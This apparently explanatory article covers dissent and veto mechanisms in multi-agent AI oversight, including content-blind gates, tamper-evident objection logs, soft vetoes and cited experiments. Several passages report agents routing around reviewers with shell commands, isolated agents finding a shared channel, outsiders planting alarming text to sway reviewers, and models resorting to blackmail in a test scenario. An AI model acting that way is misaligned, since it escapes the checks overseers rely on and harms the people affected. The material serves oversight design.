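# Dissent and Veto Mechanisms in Multi-Agent Oversight Systems

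## What an objection is and what it can do

Dissent and veto mechanisms are rules for what happens when one AI agent in a group objects to something the group is about to do. They belong to systems in which some agents propose actions, others check the proposals, and a program or a person then lets each action through or holds it back. An agent here is a large language model running in a loop, in which it plans a step, acts through its tools, takes in the result and plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls a system multi-agent once two or more agents can affect what each other does or knows. The companies consulted for the report in mid-2026 had rarely connected agents on purpose, apart from coding tools that hand sub-tasks to worker agents, so the designs are well ahead of practice.

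The idea comes from ordinary offices, where a sensible firm doesn't let the same clerk request and approve a payment. Agents can also develop such rules without a designer. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. Agents meant to work in isolation had found a shared channel and adopted conventions for holding, vetoing and stopping work.

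### The parts of the system

Builders use different names for the parts of these systems, but the parts are much the same everywhere. A proposer puts forward an action. Reviewers look at it and approve, object or stay silent. A gate, which may be a few lines of code, a vote count, another model or a person, decides whether the action goes ahead. An executor carries the action out. The humans responsible for the system can see what the agents are doing, step in, and change the rules.

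*LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026), a design from Meta, runs these parts as separate components around one shared log. A Driver first writes the intended action to the log. Voters read the entry and add their votes, a Decider adds a commit or an abort, and the Executor acts only on a commit. The paper deals mainly with the parts of a single agent, but the voting does not require that they belong to one agent. Whether a vote can stop an action depends entirely on a policy setting that only privileged administrators can change. Under one setting, the Decider commits without requiring any votes, so a vote against the action has no effect. Under another, a rule-based checker and a language model must both agree, so either can stop the action.

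Separating speaking, authorising and acting also helps. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a $100 expense claim that nobody has approved. One agent can pass on the false report of approval without having the right to sign the approval itself. Two of three designated parties must sign before the payment is valid, and money moves only if an executor requests it and the payment tool accepts the signatures. In trials with invalid proofs, the models Nemotron and Llama requested the forbidden action 52.1% and 54.2% of the time, and the tool blocked every request. But the tool checks only the signatures, not whether the claim is true, so a false claim passes if an attacker controls two signers.

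An imaginary company runs its accounts on such a system. A bookkeeping agent proposes to draft the monthly report, correct a record, pay a new supplier's first invoice, and change the approval rules so that small payments skip review. Three agents review the proposals, one for arithmetic, one for budget and one for security. A payment agent has access to the bank, and the finance director is responsible for the whole system. The arithmetic and budget reviewers approve the payment, but the security reviewer objects because nobody has confirmed that the bank account on the invoice belongs to the supplier.

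"Security reviewer" is a role, a position in the system whose powers are set by the rules, whichever model fills it. The four proposals belong to different action classes, which are categories of actions subject to the same rules, usually grouped by their stakes and how easily someone can undo the result. A bad draft is easy to throw away, but money sent to a stranger may be impossible to recover, and a loosened approval rule affects every later payment.

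### Objecting, abstaining, refusing and vetoing

An objection is a statement by an agent or person in the system that a proposed action should not go ahead as it stands. An objection can sometimes be remedied. For example, a security reviewer may no longer object to a payment once somebody has phoned the supplier.

An abstention takes no side, which makes it much harder to interpret. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) models human bodies that decide by consensus. Each member can support a proposal, stand aside or veto it, and the proposal passes if nobody vetoes. The minutes look the same whether a member stands aside because it mildly likes the proposal but doesn't care to say so in public, because it dislikes the proposal but would gain nothing by blocking it, or because it would gain from blocking it now but fears losing cooperation later.

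Their model bounds how much a log can reveal. Suppose *M* decisions passed, and the log shows that somebody stood aside in *D* of them and that every responder voiced support in *E* of them. The share that passed with at least one member standing aside then lies between *D/M* and 1 − *E/M*. If the company's log covers 100 approved payments, with a recorded abstention on 10 and full recorded support on 60, the true share is between 10% and 40%. If the log records only that the payments were approved, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

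*Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that language model agents that gave way to a majority still carried an internal representation of the premise behind their original answer. This doesn't establish that they believed the premise, but it does mean that a reviewer's assent is weak evidence that it had no objection.

The effect of silence on a proposal depends on the rules. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for shared knowledge bases, has a fast track on which items pass if nobody objects, so abstaining there helps the item pass. In *PerMIT* (2026), which concerns agents' shared memory, a participant's first rejection of an item produces a signed log entry that can open a dispute. If the same participant rejects the item again within the period, the log records the repeat as corroboration if the item is already frozen, and otherwise as an advisory flag with no effect. A user who just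 closes the dialog leaves no record.

An agent can also refuse to do its own part, as the payment agent would if it left the money where it was. Whether that stops the payment depends on who else can make it. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) defines a minimal sufficient coalition as a group that can bring about an outcome but couldn't do so without every one of its members. In its banking example, a Case Handler with direct payment access is such a coalition alone. If a separate Payment Reviewer has to approve, the only such coalition is the two together. A participant can block an outcome if it belongs to every minimal sufficient coalition for that outcome. By that test, a refusal amounts to a veto when nobody else can do the job, and a reviewer has no veto if the payment can go through without its approval.

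Routes around an objector are common. Chen and colleagues checked 599 outcomes across several coding agents. In OpenCode, Plan mode restricts ordinary file editing, but a single participant could still reach the same 537 outcomes as in the unrestricted Build mode, because shell commands could still produce them. In OpenAI's Codex, moving from approval mode to Full Access hardly changed what the system could do, but 279 outcomes no longer required a second participant. If the bookkeeping agent can upload a payment file straight to the bank, the security reviewer cannot prevent a payment by blocking the payment agent.

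A veto, then, is an objection with force behind it, and the force varies:

- A soft veto delays an action, raises the support it needs or forces reconsideration. Others can answer it or outweigh it.
- A hard veto stops an action however many others support it. A group in which every member holds one can deadlock.
- An institutional veto is a hard veto that standing rules attach to an office or body, whoever holds it. If the company replaced the model behind its security reviewer, the veto would pass to the replacement.

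Some systems also have a break-glass path, an emergency route around the normal rules that only authorised humans can open. Its use is logged at the time and reviewed afterwards. In the *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026), by contrast, a human may authorise a new action or change a rule, but the approval does not turn a failed check into a passed one, and the new action has to go through the checks again.

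### Stopping an action and influencing a decision

Discussions of vetoes often conflate whether an objection can stop an action with whether its wording affects the decision. Either can be true without the other, so four arrangements are possible.

| | Wording has no effect on the decision | Wording can change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **The objection cannot stop the action by itself** | A record only | Advice that a judge weighs |
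| **The objection can stop the action** | A formal veto signal | An objection that blocks if its reasons pass a test |

The record-only arrangement produces a dissent record, a stored entry showing who objected to which action, when and why. In an example from *Grounded Continuation* (2026), Alice, a product lead, decides a technical question over Bob's doubts. Bob accepts the decision without retracting his argument, and the system marks the issue as resolved with dissent. In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) suggest that such an entry could include the objecting agent (a security reviewer in their example), the strength of its opposition, its rationale and the decision file that preserves it. They also found that, as of June 2026, none of the five protocols they examined, which agents use to reach tools and each other, had a native way to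 express dissent, voting or escalation to a human, so a builder who wants a dissent record has to define one.

A formal veto signal is a reviewer's "no", issued in an agreed format, that stops an action. A gate that responds to such signals is content-blind if it acts only on who objected, to what and with which signal, and never on the wording of the objection. The payment would stop whether the security reviewer attached a page of reasoning or a single word. The signal is binding because software enforces it. *VReAct* (2026), a design for checking agents' work, similarly distinguishes a verdict that a controller enforces from advice that the acting agent may ignore.

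Other designs let an objection block a proposal only if its reasons pass a test. In the *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), an objection counts if it names a concrete technical issue that someone can check. The proposal then can't pass until the objector withdraws the objection or acknowledges a written rebuttal. An unconfirmed bank account would probably qualify, but a vague suspicion of the supplier would not, even if the supplier were a fraud. Automating the test doesn't remove this problem. *VReAct* points out that a fixed rule gives the same answer every time but still passes any fault it doesn't describe.

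Advice leaves the decision with whoever receives it. *Collective Reasoning, Single-Writer Execution* (2026) describes specialist agents that have no tools. They send comments through a read-only channel to the one agent that can act, and that agent decides what to do with them. A well-argued objection may change that decision, but so may a bad one that sounds convincing.

### Sound objections ignored, sound actions blocked

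Each arrangement can fail in two ways. The company may ignore a sound objection and pay a fraudster. It may also stop an action that should have gone ahead, called a false block, and leave an honest supplier unpaid.

Ali's experiment shows both errors in the same data. A reviewer could recommend a replacement for a model's proposal, and Ali applied two rules to the same review. Under broad override, any readable recommendation took effect. Under an evidence gate, a recommendation took effect only if a mechanical check confirmed that the proposal broke a binding constraint and the replacement didn't. In 96 tasks about choosing public projects within a budget, broad override spoiled 57 correct proposals when the reviewer was Qwen3-8B and 39 when it was Mistral-Small-24B, while the gate spoiled none. But when the proposal was permissible but second-best, Qwen found the best option in 49 of 96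 cases and Mistral in 84, and the gate rejected all of these improvements because no constraint had been broken. It also rejected two of Qwen's correct repairs of real violations because the accompanying evidence failed the check.

So changing the rule mostly exchanged one error for the other. Which rule does better depends on how often proposals are already correct. Among permissible proposals in these tasks, the gate did better when more than 46.2% were already correct for Qwen, or 68.3% for Mistral. In a second set of tasks, where broad override spoiled 85 of 96 correct proposals for each model, the thresholds were 2.3% for Qwen and 6.6% for Mistral.

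Ali also gave the reviewers an explicit choice to retain, replace or escalate each proposal. Qwen left every correct proposal alone but let 19 of 48 violations stand. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals, and neither model ever escalated. These are two small models on synthetic tasks, and replacing a proposal is a stronger power than blocking it, so the rates won't carry over to a payment system. The trade-off between missing violations and overriding correct proposals probably will, unless the reviewers themselves improve. The loss can be small in a favourable case. Balakrishnan and colleagues report that pairing a rule-based voter with a language model stopped every unwanted action for one model on a standard benchmark of attacks, but reduced that model's performance on legitimate work by 3%.

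A sound objection can also disappear before it reaches any gate. Reid and colleagues list conformity among the main risks of these systems, because models trained to be agreeable tend to agree with their peers. In the model presented in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026), discussion can overturn a wrong initial majority only if agents withhold dissent at a rate below *c\** = *γ*/(*γ* + *a*), where *γ* is the net rate at which agents correct themselves towards the right answer and *a* is the rate at which they come to adopt an answer they have merely stated. This critical rate is 75% if correction is three times as fast as adoption, and 50% if the two are equal.

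### What might happen to the payment

When a security reviewer objects to a payment and two other agents approve it, designers disagree about what the objection should do. Some would let the payment proceed and keep the objection on file for auditors. Others would hold the payment until someone answers the reviewer's concern about the bank account or enough support builds up to outweigh it. A hard veto would stop the payment however many other agents approve. A graded scheme might give the reviewer a veto over payments and rule changes but only a right to comment on draft reports. Those who worry about emergencies would accept a strong veto as long as an authorised human, and never another agent, can override it. Designers also disagree about whether the gate should consider the reviewer's reasons, since an agent that can explain a danger can also use its explanations to manipulate the outcome.

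## Recording objections without letting them stop the action

At a minimum, an objector can have the objection recorded. The imaginary company pays its new supplier, and the security reviewer's complaint about the unconfirmed bank account goes into a log where an auditor can find it. There is a good argument for this approach, even though it looks like a poor substitute for stopping the payment, and it starts with the downsides of objecting.

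Suppose, using made-up figures, that wrongly blocking an invoice costs the company $100 in late fees and staff time, while paying a fraudster costs $900. If an objection stops the payment, a reviewer should object only when it puts the chance of fraud above 100/(100 + 900), or 10%. If the objection is only recorded, somebody spends $1 of working time reading it, and the early warning saves $90 of the loss if the supplier is a fraud. Objecting is then worthwhile at any chance of fraud above 1/90, or about 1.1%. A reviewer with a 5% suspicion should therefore object only under the second rule.

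False alarms also add up across reviewers. If three reviewers each independently object to 5% of sound payments, and any of them can stop a payment, the company blocks 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of its sound payments. If the company only records objections, it blocks no sound payments, but it also makes every fraudulent payment the reviewers flagged.

A record also preserves the minority's reasons. When the supplier turns out to be fake six months later, investigators can learn from a written objection what the security reviewer suspected and what the others knew when they approved, which a tally of two votes to one would not show. Since AI agents often give way to a majority, the reviewer should file its view before it sees anyone else's.

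Logging objections without letting them block an action also keeps outsiders from stopping work by manipulating reviewers. Reviewers read invoices, emails and web pages, any of which an outsider may have written. If an objection could block the action, anyone who could get a sufficiently alarming paragraph in front of a reviewer could stop work.

### A gate that ignores the wording

Protection against alarming text depends on the gate being content-blind, which has a precise definition. Let *c* be the class of the proposed action. Each reviewer *i* has a role *rᵢ*, sends a signal *sᵢ* from a short fixed list (approve, abstain, object, veto), and may attach a text *tᵢ*. The gate's decision *D* is content-blind if

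*D*(*c*; (*r₁*, *s₁*, *t₁*), …, (*rₙ*, *sₙ*, *tₙ*)) = *D*(*c*; (*r₁*, *s₁*, *t₁′*), …, (*rₙ*, *sₙ*, *tₙ′*))

for every possible set of replacement texts *t′*. In other words, the decision is a function *g* of the action class, the roles and the signals alone. A signal counts only if the gate can authenticate it, usually by checking a digital signature that only the holder of that role could have produced.

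Record-only objection adds a second condition, that changing any reviewer's "object" to "abstain" never changes the value of *g*, so an objection affects *g* no more than an abstention does, whatever its wording.

The company can still allow vetoes by setting *g* so that a "veto" from the security reviewer always stops a payment and never stops a draft report. That gate is content-blind too. If the reviewer attached the same paragraph to either label, the payment would go through with "object" and stop with "veto".

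An objection's wording can easily affect the decision by accident. This happens if a language model reads the objection to work out which signal the reviewer meant, or which class the action belongs to. It also happens if an odd character in the text crashes the logging program and the gate treats the crash as a "no". A builder can test for this by replaying old decisions with the objection texts blanked out, scrambled or rewritten to sound catastrophic, and treating any change in the outcome as a bug.

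The definition also assumes the signals are fixed, but in a running system the text can change them. If the budget reviewer reads the security reviewer's warning before voting, it may switch from "approve" to "veto", and the wording has then affected the payment even though the gate is content-blind. Collecting every signal before anyone sees the texts prevents this. It doesn't help if an outsider fools the security reviewer itself into sending a veto. Whether reasons should ever affect the gate's decision is a separate dispute with its own experiments, which are covered later.

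### What goes into the record

An entry that somebody can act on later needs a little more than the one Kang and Diponegoro propose.

| Field | Entry for the supplier payment |
|---|---|
| Action | Payment request 4417, second version, $8,200, with a fingerprint of the exact request |
| Objector | Security reviewer, with the model and version filling the role, the time and a signature |
| Reasons | Nobody has confirmed that the account on the invoice belongs to the supplier |
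| Predicted harm | 15% chance that the money reaches a stranger, which should come to light within 60 days |
| Condition for reopening | The supplier reports that it has not received the money, or the bank flags the account |
| Reply | Finance director, next day: phoned the supplier on a known number and confirmed the account |

The action field has to identify one version of the proposal, because proposers change their requests to get them approved. van Elteren and Kleshnina point out that an objection to an earlier draft does not show that the objector stood aside from the text the group adopted. If the bookkeeping agent halves the payment after a complaint, the old complaint may no longer apply.

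The objector field needs more than the role's name, since the company may replace the model behind it. In an international report on AI safety research and agent risk, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing AI agents. They caution that practice around multi-agent systems is less settled than it is for some of the other principles.

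The reviewer should predict harm specifically enough that the prediction could turn out to be wrong, unlike "This payment is risky." If each prediction includes a probability and a date, the company can check, after a few hundred entries, whether the reviewer's 15% warnings come true about 15% of the time.

A log is tamper-evident if nobody can alter it without leaving a trace. The standard method uses a hash function *H*, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. Each new fingerprint covers the new entry *eₖ* together with the previous fingerprint:

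*hₖ* = *H*(*hₖ₋₁*, *eₖ*)

If someone edits entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An administrator with full control of the log could recompute the whole chain, so the company should regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone the administrator doesn't control, such as its auditor. Signatures stop the administrator from inventing objections in the reviewer's name, if the administrator doesn't hold the reviewer's key. Replies and corrections go in as new entries, leaving the old ones unchanged.

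The chain cannot reveal an objection that never reached the log, so the logging program should return a signed, numbered receipt for each objection. A reviewer holding receipt 41 can then prove that an entry is missing.

### Bob's objection

*Grounded Continuation* has the most detailed worked example of a recorded dissent. The example is a conversation the researchers wrote themselves to test their software, so it shows how the bookkeeping works but not how often real teams behave this way.

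Alice, the product lead, wants users of a document editor to see one another's changes live, and wants it within six weeks. The team leans towards a software library, Yjs. Bob, a senior engineer, objects that Yjs keeps a permanent trace of every edit, so a document edited for months could carry 10 to 50 times more bookkeeping data than content. Switching away later would take a six-month rewrite. Bob puts the chance that Yjs is fine for current use at about 80%, but the plans for the second quarter include long-running project documents. Alice chooses Yjs for the launch because those plans aren't confirmed, and asks Bob to write up the risk with thresholds for when to start worrying. Bob agrees, and asks the team to record that he finds the decision short-sighted and would have preferred a rival library, ShareDB.

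The software stores Alice's decision with links to what it depends on, including three assumptions. Documents are short, people edit them in bursts, and the long-running documents remain unconfirmed. The software records Bob's dissent among his public commitments but does not add Alice's decision to them.

A week later, in the test that follows, the company confirms the long-running documents. The software follows the links back from the failed assumption, finds that only Alice's decision depended on it, and reports that decision for re-evaluation without reversing it. The re-evaluation starts from Bob's storage figures, with ShareDB as the alternative. The team doesn't have to revisit its reasons for rejecting a system built from scratch, because those depended on the six-week deadline, which hasn't changed.

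On 64 scenarios from a separate benchmark, a search that followed every link found exactly the right set of affected steps in all 64, while a search that went only one link back did so in 13. Both searches were given the correct links. In a live conversation, a language model has to work out the role of each remark, and the four models tested labelled between 33% and 65% of Bob and Alice's 19 turns exactly right. Because an assumption the model misses will never trigger anything, it seems safer to have the objector fill in the reopening condition directly.

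The software's rules in this case can also turn a recorded objection into a block. A person with authority can close an issue over dissent only if no recorded objection targets the adopted option. Bob's storage objections were filed against an earlier version of the Yjs plan, in which users' computers would connect directly to one another. The adopted version used a central server but had the same storage problem. If the model had filed one of Bob's objections against that version, Alice could not have closed the issue on it as it stood. Whether Bob's objections blocked the decision therefore depended on where a language model filed them. A builder who wants to record objections without giving them the power to block should drop that rule.

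### Endorsing, standing aside and vetoing

Bob neither endorsed nor blocked the decision. In van Elteren and Kleshnina's model of consensus, this would count as standing aside, and the model helps explain when people do it.

Each member compares its options with standing aside, which scores zero. Supporting a proposal scores *h* − Δ, where *h* is how much the member favours the proposal (negative if it is opposed) and Δ is the cost of taking any public stance. A veto scores *G* − β*L*. Here *G* is the immediate gain from blocking and β*L* is the discounted value of the future cooperation that a veto would put at risk. The gain from blocking is

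*G* = −*h* − Δ − *c* − *b*

where *c* is an extra cost of using a veto and *b* is what the member gains from the group reaching any decision at all.

With van Elteren and Kleshnina's illustrative values (Δ = 0.5, *c* = 0.25, *b* = 0.5), a member with *h* = −1 dislikes the proposal but would lose 0.25 by blocking it, so it stands aside. A member with *h* = −2 would gain 0.75 by blocking, so it vetoes the proposal unless future cooperation is worth at least that much.

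Bob publicly opposed the decision without blocking it, an option the model leaves out. The model can easily be extended by scoring a recorded dissent as −Δ plus whatever the objector gains from having it on file. If that gain is zero, staying silent is better however strongly the member disagrees. A dissent record that members will use therefore needs a low Δ, meaning no punishment for using it, and some prospect that the entry will matter. People do seem to respond to Δ. Van Elteren and Kleshnina cite research finding that European ministers sometimes avoid recording their opposition to escape political blame at home.

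The model also suggests that a group gives up more demanding proposals when every member can block. Each member has a limit on how demanding a proposal it will let through, so the member with the lowest limit can block a proposal that all the others would accept. Van Elteren and Kleshnina examined 366 proposals submitted to meetings under the Antarctic Treaty, where any of the governing states present can block. The meetings adopted 80% of proposals to revise existing arrangements at the session where states submitted them, against 38% of proposals for new arrangements. That fits the idea that vetoes favour the status quo, but proposals for new arrangements may also be harder to get right. Meetings more often deferred these proposals or agreed to them without a formal instrument than recorded a failure to agree.

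States accept this partly because no higher authority could make them obey a majority. A company that runs its own gate has that authority over its agents, so it has less reason to copy the treaty's rule.

### Two government precedents

The US State Department has had a formal route for recorded dissent since 1971. During the Vietnam War, staff signed a statement against the campaign in Cambodia, and President Nixon's first impulse was to fire them. According to *The State of Dissent in the Foreign Service*, from the American diplomats' professional association, AFSA, the department resisted and the signers kept their jobs. The department then wrote into its rules that officers who could not agree with a report or recommendation could submit a dissenting statement "without fear of pressure or penalty". AFSA's *The State Department Dissent Channel* explains that the first version had no guidelines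 on who could dissent or to whom. The current manual (U.S. Department of State, 2025) repeats the promise in almost the same words and names the Dissent Channel as one way to submit dissent.

By 1998 the U.S. Department of State was also promising to answer dissent, though the disputed policy continued in the meantime. Its manual chapter *Dissent Channel* (1998) says that US citizen employees should be able to express dissenting views on substantive policy "in a manner which ensures serious, high-level review and response".

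Two details are worth copying. The department treats the identity of a message's author as highly sensitive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"*. Messages in the channel are also exempt from the department's review of employees' public communications. The equivalent for AI agents would be to write an objection straight to the log, without passing it through the proposer or another model that summarises it.

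The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's differing professional opinion procedure adds a separate review. An employee who disagrees with the agency's position on a technical or safety matter can file a written opinion. A panel convened for that case reviews it, a senior manager issues a decision, and the employee can appeal. This prevents the objection from being handled solely by the manager whose position it challenges, a risk in any system where people answer complaints about their own decisions.

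### Giving an AI model somewhere to object

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, dated January 2026, sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It allows Claude to express strong disagreement with an instruction or a form of oversight through legitimate channels, and to refuse, as a conscientious objector, to take part in a project it finds morally abhorrent. Claude may not lie, sabotage the work, secretly hold back effort or try to escape control. If an appropriate person tells it to stop, it should not use any of these means to carry on.

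Anthropic also wants Claude to raise concerns before it starts a task, comparing it to a surgeon who should decline an operation beforehand rather than walk out halfway through. A payment agent, for example, should object before it sends the first payment in a batch.

Anthropic's reasons for caution about independent action also bear on how much force an agent's objection should have. Claude often sees only part of the situation and can't always check a claim or consult a colleague. Someone may be deceiving it to provoke a harmful intervention, and a mistake by one copy can recur across many conversations. These reasons favour having an agent that acts on its own initiative record its objection rather than block the action. They are weaker reasons against a veto that the company has deliberately assigned to its security reviewer, because using that veto is a legitimate channel. Anthropic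 also commits to trying to develop ways for Claude to flag disagreement, and it warns that training may not produce the behaviour the document describes.

Some evidence suggests that having a channel changes what models do. Francesca Gomez's 2025 study, described in *Can we steer AI models toward safer actions*, tested methods that companies use against insider threats, including escalation channels and compliance bulletins. It applied them to ten models in a scenario built by Anthropic, in which an AI agent at a simulated company can resort to blackmail. The best mitigation reduced the blackmail rate across all the models from 38.7% to 0.85% without retraining.

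This roughly 45-fold drop suggests that some harmful behaviour comes from models having no acceptable way to raise a problem. But it is the result for the best of several mitigations in one simplified scenario. An escalation channel also differs from a plain log entry because it puts a problem in front of somebody who may act on it. Gomez measured whether the models behaved better, not whether their complaints were sound or whether answering them improved anyone's decisions.

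### Does a record change anything if nobody has to answer?

The obvious complaint is that the payment still goes out. If the finance director never opens the log, the security reviewer's objection has no effect, and the company may be worse off for believing it has a safeguard.

The State Department's experience lends some support to the complaint. The Foreign Service Journal (2017) reported that the Dissent Channel received about 10 messages a year on average and that only a handful had affected policy. The Foreign Service Journal (2023) counted 404 messages in the department's retired holdings. Even if "a handful" means ten, that is about 2.5%. The $90 saving in the invoice example assumed that somebody would act on a sound warning. If the chance of that is 2.5%, the expected saving falls to $2.25, and an objection that costs $1 makes sense only when the reviewer thinks fraud is at least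 44% likely, compared with 10% for an objection that stops the payment.

The comparison is harsh on the channel, because it was meant for people whose views could not get through by ordinary routes. Their messages went to officials who had strong reasons to disagree, so a low success rate could be expected. The channel did occasionally work. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service* describes a cable in which the US mission in Geneva opposed a ban on voting for new budget items in international bodies. The official behind the ban objected strenuously, but an assistant secretary supported the cable, and the dispute went twice to more senior officials. They kept the ban but allowed the ambassador to the UN to make exceptions. The dissent had an effect because it reached people who could overrule the official behind the ban.

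Requiring a reply to an objection helps only if the right person has to give it. The State Department required replies to dissent messages, yet most messages did not change policy. With AI agents the requirement could be even less effective, because a model can write a courteous reply to every objection in seconds. A stricter rule would require the responder to change the action, reject the objection with evidence, or set a condition for reconsidering. For serious actions, the responder should be a named human who did not propose or approve them.

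Deadlines stop objections from sitting unread. If nobody replies to the security reviewer within a day, the entry can go automatically to the finance director's superior. The gate remains content-blind because the deadline depends only on the objection signal, not its text.

Reopening conditions look like the best of the three remedies, because they don't depend on persuading someone who has just said no. Bob never changed Alice's mind, and because of the roadmap he didn't need to. The condition has to be one that a program or a clerk can check, such as "the supplier reports by the 30th that it has not received the money". People would argue about whether a condition like "if the supplier proves dishonest" had been met. The condition also can't be very broad, or it would bring back every decision every week.

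Even so, a company could set up all of this mainly for show. The Foreign Service Journal (2011) argues that the Nixon administration distorted the Dissent Channel by presenting it to the public as a way to give rank-and-file diplomats more influence, and AFSA's history says the channel was meant to keep dissent out of the press. Counting how many objections led to a change, and how many losses had an objection on file beforehand, would reveal fairly quickly whether a log is just for show. If many losses had prior objections but almost no objections led to a change, the reviewers are seeing the problems and nobody is acting on their objections.

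The remedies work best for actions that the company can undo or will repeat. It can withdraw a draft report a day later, and a warning about one invoice may stop the next payment to the same account. But a bank transfer to a stranger may be unrecoverable before anyone reads the objection, and then neither a prompt reply nor a reopening condition will bring the money back. For the objection to affect that payment, the company has to hold the money until someone has answered it.

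## Letting an objection delay an action until it is answered

A soft veto suits the security reviewer's complaint because nobody knows yet whether the supplier is a fraud, and one phone call would probably settle the question.

In the invoice example, where a wrong block costs $100 and a fraud costs $900, suppose that holding a payment for a day costs $20 in staff time and that a phone call exposes nine frauds in ten. If the reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance of fraud, a hold saves 0.05 × 0.9 × $900, or $40.50, on average, for a net gain of $20.50. A recorded objection gains only $3.50, because most of the money has gone by the time anyone reads it. Blocking the payment loses $50 on average, because the supplier is probably honest. If nobody makes the phone call during the hold, the delay loses $20.

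The rule is also attractive because it is meant to keep anyone from deciding the outcome just by taking a position. The two reviewers who approved the payment should not be able to ignore the third, and the third should not be able to stop the payment by refusing to discuss it. Whether this works depends largely on who decides if an answer is good enough.

### Four ways to slow an action down

The simplest soft veto is a fixed delay. The constitution of Holacracy, a system for running organisations through written roles and rules, has a similar rule for spending. Somebody who wants to spend money announces the plan and the reason in writing, then waits a reasonable time. Anyone who receives the announcement can escalate the spending, which stops it until the person who escalated it or whoever holds the authorising role reverses the escalation. At the imaginary company, the security reviewer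 could hold the invoice and the finance director could release it.

An objection can also raise the number of approvals an action needs. In a small group, the new requirement can easily be set too high. If *m* of *n* reviewers object, the others can outvote them only if the number of approvals required, *k*, satisfies *k* ≤ *n* − *m*. With three reviewers and one objection, raising the requirement from two approvals to three creates a hard veto, because only two reviewers are left to approve. The company could avoid this by adding the finance director as a fourth voter and requiring three approvals out of four.

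Forced reconsideration sends the action back to its proposer, who has to reply to the objection or amend the action before the reviewers decide again. Where a system chooses between scored options, an objection can instead lower an action's score, so that the action has to be more useful to be chosen.

A gate can apply a delay or a higher threshold without reading the objection. Reconsideration is harder to automate because somebody has to read the objection and the reply.

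### How many objectors should it take?

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes rules for forcing reconsideration in public consultations where a language model drafts a statement for a group and participants check whether it represents them fairly. A participant can challenge any clause that misrepresents their contribution, with an explanation of up to 100 words. To prevent flooding, each participant gets three challenges per round, but members of under-represented groups get more. Their suggested allowance is 3 + 2(1 − *p*), where *p* is the group's share of the participants.

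In Zaghouani's worked example, 12 of 200 participants want a transport policy to cover access for disabled people. The formula would give each of them 4.88 challenges, which a builder would have to round. One of these participants challenges a clause that mentions inclusive design but leaves out wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The system offers three new wordings, the challenger picks one, and the dispute ends without a human facilitator.

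Participants also have a veto, but it only triggers reconsideration, and only if enough of them support it. Zaghouani suggests a threshold of 20% of active participants. In the example, that would be 40 people, so the 12 could not reach it alone, however many challenges they were allowed. In a group of three reviewing agents, one objector is already 33%, so a percentage borrowed from a large consultation could let any one agent force reconsideration every time. A small group should therefore set the threshold as a number of reviewers.

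Zaghouani's design aims to review each challenge within four hours and sends disputes still unresolved after that to human facilitators. If 200 people are each allowed at least three challenges, they could file more than 600 in a round, so the target may be optimistic. Zaghouani presents no results from running the design.

### Six reviewers and six proposals

Researchers at the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander ran a procedure in which agents had to deal with one another's objections. In *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, six AI reviewers judged six proposals under four decision rules. The proposals were designs for Byzantine consensus, which lets a group of computers agree on a result even when some are faulty or send false information.

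All six proposals met four requirements before review began. Each design had to work whenever fewer than a third of the computers were faulty, and the number of messages could grow no faster than the square of the number of computers. Each proposal also needed complete arguments for safety and liveness, which mean roughly that the computers never settle on conflicting results and that they always reach a result eventually. The explanation could be at most 500 words.

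Three reviewers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three used GPT-4. Each had its own speciality, such as proofs, simplicity or cost. Each reviewer scored every proposal between 0 and 1 using a fixed questionnaire, recommended accepting or vetoing it, and listed objections.

Under the first rule, unanimity, one veto rejected a proposal, and the group accepted none of the six. Reviewers focused on proofs objected to the efficient designs, and those focused on efficiency objected to the designs with clear proofs. The second rule averaged the six scores and accepted any proposal that reached 0.6. All six passed because high scores made up for low ones.

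The researchers then asked the reviewers to design their own rule. It had to accept more proposals than unanimity did, without reducing the decision to a single score. The reviewers came up with five steps:

1. Reject a proposal if another one scores at least as high with every reviewer and higher with at least one.
2. For each reviewer, subtract the proposal's score from the highest score that reviewer gave to any proposal. Reject the proposal if the largest of these gaps exceeds a fixed limit.
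3. Count the reviewers whose score reaches a support threshold. The proposal qualifies if there are enough of them. Later rounds lower the threshold, require fewer supporters, or both.
4. Check the objections that name a verifiable defect, such as a missing case in a proof. The proposal passes if, in a round where it has enough support, the objectors have withdrawn each of these or acknowledged a rebuttal.
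5. Reject the proposal if it has not passed by the final round.

Two proposals passed under this rule. The reviewers then suggested changes to its settings, and five of the six approved the new version, one more than required. Under the revised rule, the same two proposals passed, along with a third.

Only step 4 lets anyone answer an objection. In step 2, one reviewer's low score can eliminate a proposal without a stated reason. If a reviewer gave its favourite proposal 0.9 and another 0.4, and the largest allowed gap were 0.4, the gap of 0.5 would eliminate the second proposal however much the other five reviewers liked it. Step 5 helps a stubborn objector, who can refuse to acknowledge any rebuttal until the rounds run out. Because the reviewers' scores stay fixed, later rounds can reduce the support required but can't account for reviewers changing their minds.

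The study shows that agents can write and run such a rule, but it provides very little evidence about whether the rule makes good decisions. Each rule ran only once, and the number of accepted proposals doesn't measure the quality of the decisions, because there was no independent standard for which proposals should have passed. Averaging may have been right to accept all six, since they all met the hard constraints. The paper acknowledges both limits.

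The rise from zero to two is also less impressive than it looks, because the reviewers had already seen the deadlock over these same proposals and been told to accept more. The paper doesn't report the gap limit, the support thresholds or which step eliminated each rejected proposal, so the objections in step 4 may never have decided a case.

### Testing whether an objection is valid

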